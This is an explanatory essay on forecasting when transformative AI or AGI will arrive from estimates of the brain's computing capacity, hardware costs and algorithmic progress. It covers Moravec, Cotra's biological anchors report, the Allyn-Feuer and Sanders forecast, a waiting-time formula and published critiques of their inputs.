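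Moravec also matched particular abilities to computer speeds. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches and 100 MIPS to follow a road. This is decent evidence that slow computers had limited progress on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, because the series ends at about 10,000 MIPS and the estimate for the brain is 10,000 times higher.

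Moravec expected machines to match people some time after the hardware became cheap. Some readers have taken the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" in *Mind Children* as a forecast of human-level AI by 2028, while others read the passage as being about computing power alone. His *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date by which robots whose brains run 100 trillion instructions per second will start to rival human intelligence. In 2009 he also pushed the hardware date later. Grace reports that he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that home computers, then at about 10,000 MIPS, would need another 20 or 30 years to match the brain's computing power, or 13 doublings at 18 to 27 months each.

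None of these dates accounts for the computation needed for training, although Moravec expected it to be large. In the 1998 paper he imagined that factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, would process the training data and produce programs to copy into the robots. If the robot's computer matched the speed of a brain, the supercomputer would run at 10¹⁷ instructions per second and perform about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions in a year.

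### From running speed to training compute

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, treats training as the main expense. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI is transformative AI, which would have an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra had in mind a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

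For each future year, Cotra estimated how many FLOP a developer could afford for one training run, and compared this with a probability distribution for the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative system. The share of the distribution below the affordable amount is the probability that someone could train such a system by then. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the report, its key assumption is that a trained system that uses about as much computation as a human brain is likely to be transformative.

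Cotra's forecast starts from the brain's capacity, with a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, to run at human speed. The factor of ten allows for designs less efficient than the brain's.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The neural networks of 2020 typically did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they processed. Cotra estimated that a system would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep up with people, who speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a system running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the number of synapses in the brain.

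Training compute then follows from a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the running speed in FLOP/s and P is the number of parameters. K × Pᵅ is the number of data points the system has to train on, and H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in each data point. Cotra based K and α on experiments with existing networks, which suggested that α is about 0.8. Doubling the parameters therefore requires about 1.7 times as many data points.

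With a horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median requirement is 10³¹ FLOP. At a running speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, that corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ data points, since 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹. A tenfold error in the running speed leads to roughly a hundredfold error in training compute, because a system that does ten times as many FLOP per second usually has about ten times as many parameters and so needs more data as well.

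### Horizon length

A language model that predicts the next fragment of text gets feedback on every fragment, so its horizon is about a second. If a system had to run a project for a year before anyone could judge the result, each data point would take a year of running time. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Her report therefore has three versions of the neural-network estimate, with median horizons of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

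Customer service is an example of useful work for which a short horizon might be enough. A developer could train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls, and then on people's ratings of its answers. Most calls last a few minutes, and much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, for which the horizon is about one word. Cotra thought short-horizon training could automate, or make far more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people did.

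The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative system may need to learn complicated new skills over months, as people do, and natural selection shaped that ability by acting on whole lifetimes. If a system can acquire the ability only by practising it, even a small share of long episodes would account for most of the training computation. For example, if 1% of episodes last a year and the rest last a second, the average is about 3.7 days.

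Cotra also tried a compromise in which the system needs fewer data points at longer horizons. A fraction *q* of the data covers the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains covers the next shortest, and so on, from one second to a billion seconds. Nobody had measured *q*, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the computation needed for training by about 150,000.

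*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* objects that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on the long one. In that case, multiplying the full number of data points by the length of the long task overestimates the compute needed. The formula may still hold when developers train directly on the long task. Cotra had anticipated part of this objection and gave the one-year version half the weight of the 8.8-hour version.

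### The six anchors

Three other estimates in the report rely on different biological quantities, which Cotra called anchors. The table lists all six, with the median number of FLOP each implies for 2020 algorithms. The last two columns give Cotra's assumptions about how fast better algorithms would lower the requirement and what it would be in 2100.

| Anchor | Weight | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
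|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that training takes more computation than any of the anchors implies, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

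The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to a fully productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

in that time. A thousand Rubin GPUs could do as much in about three days at their peak 16-bit speed. It was also only ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which was among the largest training runs of 2019.

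Cotra doubted that machines could learn with so little computation and raised the median about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. One reason was that AI systems already used far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion fragments of text, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful knowledge, such as what faces look like, that a machine would have to learn. Cotra admitted that the size of the increase was somewhat arbitrary.

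A further adjustment moved the median to 10²⁸. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so if a slightly larger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, but barely changed the others. The argument is reasonable but depends on companies knowing what a larger run would achieve.

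The genome anchor keeps the running speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but replaces the number of parameters with the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains rather than all possible brains, and researchers might do the same, though with a horizon of one to 32 years.

Cotra tested this idea by applying it to mice. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same reasoning a system with a mouse's learning ability would need 7.5 × 10⁸ data points. At 10¹¹ FLOP/s and an hour per data point, training would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $2.25 million. Researchers had already spent such sums, yet no system could learn a complicated new game within minutes. Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor but kept its weight at 10%, partly because the genome might indicate how much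 of the training must involve long horizons.

For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computing that all animals did at any moment. Most of our ancestors over that period were probably tiny, so Cotra took a population of 10²¹ creatures that each did as much as a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP/s:

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The report puts this anchor at 10⁴¹, although a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives the figure as 10⁴⁵.

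This anchor is often treated as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that it covers only the animals' brains. Researchers who wanted to repeat evolution would also have to simulate the animals' world, which could take far more computing than storing text or running a video game. But evolution was a wasteful way to design a brain. Animal populations were as large as their surroundings could support, which was probably far larger than the search required, and luck often decided which animals survived. On Cotra's numbers, AlphaStar's training used less computing than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar seems clearly more capable than the first jellyfish.

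Cotra regarded the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that its amount of computation, or a smaller amount, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. The probabilities she gave to anchors that require less computation were judgements about which shortcuts would succeed. These judgements matter a great deal, because the medians of the lowest and highest anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude.

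*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* presents the economist David Roodman's review of an early draft, which mainly criticised this "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors. Cotra's use of a weighted mixture implies that one anchor is right and nobody knows which. If all six were instead rough measurements of the same quantity, the usual Bayesian method would be to multiply the distributions together. Two equally precise measurements at 10²⁸ and 10⁴⁰ would then combine into a peak at 10³⁴, where neither had its peak. A mixture keeps both original peaks, so it preserves the chance of an early date.

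### The allowance for worse algorithms

The allowance for designs that are worse than the brain's is the least biological part of the calculation. David Schneider-Joseph criticised it in a comment on Alexander's 2026 review, and Alexander repeated the comment in *Open Thread 422*. According to Schneider-Joseph, Cotra estimated that the technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one. The reference points included dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves, and the energy efficiency of the V100 chip. Most of these have little to do with machine-learning algorithms, and Schneider-Joseph argued that they would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

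Cotra added a smaller factor to the running speed, one order of magnitude, for the same purpose. Because of the extra parameters, it raises training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

The objection is serious because the model assumes that algorithms improve, so an estimate of their current state should depend on when someone makes it. Suppose someone had done the same exercise in 2000, with the same comparisons, and found the same requirement. If better algorithms halved the requirement every two years, it would have fallen about a thousandfold by 2020. Yet repeating the exercise in 2020 would have given the original figure again.

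Alexander had not heard this point before and asked whether everyone who had worked on the report had missed it. *Open Thread 422* includes no reply from Cotra. The report does contain a partial answer, in the form of one check against the AI of its time. On Cotra's numbers, the systems of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong. But language models are so hard to compare with bees that this check could hardly detect an error of one or two orders of magnitude.

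### When the computing becomes affordable

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, according to a table of inputs to Cotra's report in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022). *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives the assumed spending on the most expensive training run as $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until one run cost 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, after which spending would grow with the economy at 3% a year.

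To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-classification networks from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much computing each one needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the best-known network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with the requirement halving every two to 3.5 years, because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined test but not at transformative AI. In a passage Alexander quotes, Cotra says this part of the model received the least time.

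A rough calculation for the medium-horizon network, which has the largest weight, shows how these inputs produce a date. AlphaStar used 10²³ FLOP and cost $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP around 2020. By 2040 the price of computing would halve eight times, so a dollar would buy 256 times as much. The largest training run would cost about $180 billion and perform about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithmic progress would halve the requirement ten times, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is as low as Cotra expected it to go. That is still about six times as much as the largest run could perform. Cheaper hardware alone would make up the difference in another six or seven years, and rising budgets would shorten the wait. The network would therefore become affordable in the mid-2040s, or later if algorithmic progress slowed as it approached its limit.

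The full mixture gave a later median because the long-horizon and evolution anchors require so much computation. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review by Alexander, summarised the report as finding a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Strictly, these are probabilities that enough computing would be affordable by those dates. Developers might still lack suitable data or training environments, or they might find a route to transformative AI that does not involve one huge training run.

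In 2020, Cotra's own forecast was close to the model's, with a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports these figures and moves the median to 2040. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, dates this change to August 2022. Cotra attributed the revisions largely to further thought and conversation, and less to events in the world. Because the median moved ten years in two without much new data, the change suggests that the original date depended heavily on judgement. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

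### A forecast below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also reasoned from the brain and from hardware, but their 2023 paper put the probability of AGI by 2043 at only 0.4%. They wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for that probability. The contest judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

They interpreted the event strictly. By 2043, AI would have to be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Merely inventing such a system would not count. They divided this into ten steps and estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

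| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production expands enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
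| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Bio Anchors' headline results don't include a figure for 2043, but a straight line between 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052 gives about 33%.

The forecasts hardly differ on the speed of hardware progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years gives a factor of 64, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude, over the same period.

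The forecasts differ greatly on how much computing the hardware must do. At about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a system that runs at Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have cost about $360 an hour in 2020. Halving the price four times, which would take ten years, would bring that below $25. At the 2020 price, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s would have cost between $3.6 million and $36 million an hour. Even after a hundredfold improvement in hardware, the system would cost at least $36,000 an hour, over a thousand times the $25 limit. Meeting that limit by 2043 would therefore require an AGI that needs far less computing than their estimate for the brain. They thought this possible, so they gave the step a probability of 16% rather than one close to zero.

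The computing requirement also affects how hard it would be to make enough chips. If AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, making them would be easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought making a billion would be nearly impossible. Their 46% estimate averages over such cases. Cotra accounted for scale through the budget for a single training run, and did not model how many factories it would take to make the chips to run enough copies to replace most workers.

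But the brain estimate accounts for only part of the disagreement. The steps for running costs and production together reduce the final probability about 14-fold, and the other eight steps reduce it about 18-fold. If computing were certain to be cheap and plentiful and the other estimates stayed the same, the final probability would rise from 0.4% to only about 5%.

Several of those other steps have no counterpart in Bio Anchors. A system could transform the economy by Cotra's definition without cheap robots, and the model leaves out wars, pandemics and regulation. Cotra also assumed that enough training compute would probably produce the necessary software, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 24% chance that researchers would both invent the algorithms and find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people. Their concern about learning resembles Cotra's about horizon length, since many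 human skills take years to acquire and depend on feedback that arrives in sequence. Cotra treated this difficulty as raising the cost of training, which falling prices would eventually make affordable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated it as a step that might fail by 2043 no matter how much computing power people could buy.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low number. They replied that all ten steps are necessary, and that they had raised their estimates for some steps to allow for success in earlier ones. For example, they gave chip production better odds than they would have without the prospect of AGI. Whether they raised these estimates enough is debatable. In a world that already had AGIs that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour, companies could put enormous numbers of them to work on robotics, so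 a 60% chance of cheap robots looks low. But as they argued, the same world might also be more prone to war and regulation. They expected AGI to be much more likely in the decades after 2043.

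## How far the date moves when a number is wrong

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's capacity is five or six orders of magnitude below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. A short formula gives the number of years by which a difference like this moves the forecast date.

### The waiting-time formula

Let S be the effective compute that a developer can afford now, R the amount that the forecast event requires, and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year. After t years the developer can afford S × gᵗ. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives the wait:

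t = log(R ÷ S) ÷ log(g)

With base-10 logarithms, log(R ÷ S) is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover and log(g) is the number covered each year. A tenfold error in R or S therefore moves the date by 1 ÷ log(g) years, however large the gap is.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives two values for g. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later data indicate 10.7-fold growth. The base-10 logarithms are 0.56 and 1.03, so a tenfold error moves the date by about 1.8 years at the slower rate and 1.0 at the faster one. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the slower rate or 12 at the faster one. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in 2042 or 2032.

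Moravec's forecasts assumed slower growth, so an error moves the date further. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fictional Moravec argues that an error of two orders of magnitude would shift the date by only about seven years. That is right if computing power doubles every year, but if it doubles every 18 months, the same error shifts the date by ten years.

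The table applies the formula to some of the disagreements about brains and training. These are illustrations, and they assume that growth stays constant.

| Difference | Orders of magnitude | Years at g = 3.6 | Years at g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold error in the requirement | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Brain capacity of 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Brain capacity of 10¹³ or 10²¹ FLOP/s | 8 | 14 | 8 |
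| Horizon length of 32 seconds or one year | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Lifetime or evolution anchor (medians) | 13 | 23 | 13 |

### From brain capacity to training compute

The two rows for brain capacity assume that training compute rises in proportion to running speed, as it does in the lifetime anchor. In Cotra's neural-network anchors, training compute rises faster because larger systems also need more data. Each order of magnitude in brain capacity adds 1.8 orders to the training requirement, so the four-order spread in brain capacity becomes a spread of about seven orders in training compute. That is a spread of 13 years in the date at the slower rate and seven years at the faster.

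Even if neuroscientists proved that the brain's capacity is exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, would still be 17 orders of magnitude above the unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime. That gap equals 31 years at the slower rate or 17 at the faster. It comes from disagreement about how much of evolution a developer would have to repeat, so better knowledge of the brain's capacity would not reduce it.

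The evolution anchor is itself also uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected proposed corrections to it. One critic's estimate for simulating the animals' environment was too small to change the total of 10⁴¹, while another's, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, raised it to 10⁶⁰. Ahuja and Schmidt's own preferred upper bound, based on the solar energy that reached the Earth, was about 2 × 10⁴⁰.

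Errors this large need not move the median much. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, so raising that anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁶⁰ mostly makes late dates later. Alexander argues that the choice of anchors hardly matters, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, though this is true only of the middle of the distribution and not of its width. Alexander adds that the differences between horizon lengths are negligible beside a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. That is harder to accept, because going from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the requirement by a million, which is six orders of magnitude, or half the gap.

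### Errors in the growth rate

A wrong growth rate moves the forecast date further when the wait is longer. Each order of magnitude in the gap takes 0.8 years longer at 3.6-fold growth a year than at 10.7-fold. The difference adds up to ten years for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and less than two years for a gap of two.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) contains a similar comparison for the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It describes finished systems, unlike Cotra's horizon length, which describes training. If the time horizon took twice as long to double, AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive 4.8 years later. If today's time horizon were half as long as measured, the delay would be only 0.6 years.

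Even perfect knowledge of hardware would leave part of the growth rate unknown. In Epoch AI's data, the physical compute used for training grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to be the rate Cotra and Davidson expected for effective compute. Better algorithms multiplied that growth rate by about 3.0. A forecaster who measured the hardware exactly but ignored algorithms would therefore predict that effective compute would take 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, rather than 12 years.

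### When growth speeds up or slows down

The growth rate has changed even in recent years. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools on it.

Cotra's inputs also imply that growth in effective compute slows after 2025. Spending on the largest training run would rise about fourfold a year until 2025, then double every two years. With cheaper hardware and better algorithms included, the run's effective compute would grow about 7-fold a year before 2025 and 2.6-fold a year from then until 2040.

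A slowdown in spending can delay the date by years. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year for five years and 3.6-fold a year after that, growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 17 years instead of 12. An error in the requirement would also move the date further, because a thirteenth order of magnitude would come when growth was slow and take 1.8 years instead of 1.0.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates delays of this kind for OpenAI. It uses the company's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. The time horizon's growth rate falls in proportion to that of compute. The delay is longer for tasks that AI must complete 80% of the time than for the same tasks at 50%, because AI reaches the 50% milestones sooner and makes more of the progress towards them while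 growth is still fast. According to *METR Time Horizons*, if companies have not built AGI before they stop scaling up compute so quickly, they might then face many years of small efficiency gains in models and chips before they build it.

If growth keeps slowing, the required compute may never become available. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude this year, and each later year adds 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the year before. Total growth would then never exceed ten orders. A requirement nine orders away would take about 22 years to reach, and one eleven orders away would never be reached. Near such a limit, a small error in the estimate of the brain's capacity could determine whether the forecast gives a date.

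Chip factories might impose a limit of this kind. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra was too optimistic about hardware, because the price of computing had recently halved only about every 3.5 years. In the discussion below it, a reader from the chip industry points out that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened one such factory in 2020 at a cost of $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080.

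Another reader replied that factories have become more productive as they have become more expensive, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. But the first reader doubted that manufacturers could switch to small, cheap factories when the large ones became unaffordable. The most advanced chips require machines that cost about €150 million each, and nobody knows how to make a smaller version. This is a good reason to distrust a hardware trend extended to 2100, but it matters much less over a ten-year wait, when the cost of a factory would rise only about sixfold.

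AI that speeds up AI research has the opposite effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between an AI that can automate coding and one that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. In this model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. But with the same compute, the AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Someone who extrapolated from the average pace of the first half would expect the second half to take another 15 months.

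The size of this effect is hard to estimate from current evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites self-reported gains in researchers' productivity of around fourfold in one document and twofold in another, and urges a great deal of caution in both. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate coding and then surpass people, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its developers' previous model did. A significant part of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before that point.

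Finally, compute may not be enough. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method while accepting most of the specific criticisms of it. The formula's date would be too early if developers lacked the right data or a way to teach a system some necessary skill, and too late if a breakthrough made the compute requirement far smaller than any of the anchors implies.

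### Criticism of the inputs to Bio Anchors

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the results of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If computers never became more cost-effective, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance rose to 52% if they became about 900 times as cost-effective, and to 78% if they became nearly 9 million times as cost-effective, as Cotra expected.

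A defender of the report replied that these results were to be expected. Cotra spread the requirement over about 20 orders of magnitude, so each additional order of affordable compute should add about five percentage points, and nostalgebraist's figures give about six. The defender also thought that seven orders was a lot of uncertainty to allow for hardware, and that it would affect the chances for the next 10 or 20 years much less. These points are persuasive, but nostalgebraist's criticism still holds for forecasts that run to the end of the century.

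Alexander replied that every forecast depends on background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that a model can still usefully calculate what follows from them. He thought AGI would probably arrive before hardware progress broke down. But he agreed with nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. He concluded that the most important input was algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing.

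In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn objected that Cotra used single values for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Cotra gave a wide distribution for the computation required, but treating these rates as known made the model's final distribution too narrow.

Using a single growth rate in the waiting-time formula can hide a wide range of dates. Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and annual growth is equally likely to be 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold. The wait is then either 22 or 12 years, with an average of nearly 17. A forecaster who first averaged the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale would get 15 years, which is a little too early on average and leaves out the ten-year spread between the two cases.

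*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection and concludes that the corrected forecast should be wider and later. Its author previously thought AI was roughly 10 to 100 years away, and saw little in the model to narrow that range. One reader correctly replied that adding uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. According to Alexander, Cotra's sensitivity analysis still gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

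Hobbhahn also changed the values themselves:

| Input | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Halving time of the price of computing | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Running speed compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third |
| Combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors | 20% | 4% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 |

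Lowering the running speed by 1.5 orders of magnitude changes training compute by 2.7 orders of magnitude in the neural-network anchors. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that moves the date by about five years, so most of the 16-year shift must come from the other changes. A more aggressive set of inputs gave a date of about 2032.

Hobbhahn's only disagreement that made the date later was his expectation of slower hardware progress, and he withdrew it in December 2023. The estimate had relied on chip speeds in 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers had moved to less precise formats, in which speeds were rising faster. By then his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier. Sarma and colleagues conclude from models like these that researchers independent of the AI companies should test the assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare the predictions with what happens.

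### Which number is most worth knowing

If the requirement is far away and growth is steady, the growth rate is the most valuable number to know. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether g is 3.6 or 10.7 and is also unsure of the requirement by four orders of magnitude. If each order of error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, the uncertainty about growth moves it more once the gap to the requirement exceeds about nine orders. If each order moves the date by one year, that threshold falls to about five orders. Algorithmic progress is the part of the growth rate that deserves the most attention, because chip prices and budgets are easier to observe.

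Knowing how much effective compute is enough is more useful when the gap is smaller. Even an exact figure for the brain's capacity leaves most of the range between the anchors open unless the forecaster also knows how efficiently machines learn compared with people. If someone showed that a machine could learn as much from a given amount of computing as a child does, the lifetime anchor would be the right one, and brain capacity would become the main unknown in the requirement.

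Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development need a different number, the share of research work that AI can do at each level of effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight inputs and none of them is the brain's capacity. It calculates the rate at which software becomes more efficient as

(L ÷ (1 − f))ᵅ × Cᶻ × E¹⁻ᵝ

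where L is the amount of human labour, f the share of research tasks that AI has automated, C the available compute and E the current efficiency of the software. When AI has automated half of the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each of the rest. The exponents α and z set how much extra labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The inputs that delay it most are β and the gain in effective compute needed to automate more tasks. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. The second input alone would push the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% of tasks took more than a 37-fold gain. Compute growth in the model is already conservative, falling from 2.6-fold per year before 2030 to 1.25-fold per year by 2058.

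Much larger shifts are possible in a model that lets progress accelerate. METR found that changing one input to the AI Futures model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This 21-year difference is about as large as the one between the lifetime and evolution anchors at 3.6-fold growth, and knowing the exact capacity of brains and computers would not remove it.

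## Arguments over whether brain numbers bear on the date

A forecaster who uses the waiting-time formula needs a figure for how much computing is enough, and people have argued since the 1970s about whether that figure can come from the brain. Moravec thought AI researchers who ignored the comparison with brains misunderstood why their work was going so slowly. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison is almost useless for predicting the date. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy when it published Bio Anchors, uses it to set rough limits on the date.

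### Raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, told AI researchers that their computers were about a million times too weak. Octopuses, crows and whales evolved intelligence separately, which suggested to him that intelligence is not especially hard to construct. So he thought researchers were struggling because they lacked processing power.

He estimated the shortfall in two ways. For vision, he started from the same million nerve fibres and ten images a second as in his later retina estimate. He took the visual cortex to be 1,000 times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so human vision performs

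10⁶ × 1,000 × 10 = 10¹⁰ single-pixel operations per second.

The PDP-10, the mainframe in Moravec's laboratory, took about 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million pixels. That is 6,250 pixels a second, which was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered his estimate of the gap to a factor of 100,000 because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

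His other method counted how much information a system can generate by changing state. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch on or off every millisecond, the brain generates 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, against at most 10⁷ for the PDP-10. The brain figure is generous because it allows each neuron 1,000 changes a second, whereas Carlsmith estimates that neurons fire once a second or less.

Moravec thought the gap would close quickly. Computing had become ten times cheaper every five years, and he expected microprocessors to cut the price a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars would then buy the power of a brain in about 1986, instead of 1991 at the usual pace.

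Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines made little progress. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and engineers can then learn from clumsy aeroplanes how to build better ones. In his view, researchers with weak computers had to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. He thought his colleagues had stopped discussing the shortage of computing power out of wishful thinking, helplessness and fear for their funding. He also accused them of snobbery, because many wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, as theoretical physicists would, and treated engineering as a detail.

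A reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), appeared among McCarthy's computer files within three weeks. Its author, presumably McCarthy, doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also thought that existing computers could reach it with good enough programs. Yet he accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". Since the date depends on the shortest path, faster computers could largely determine when AI arrives even if they were neither strictly necessary nor sufficient.

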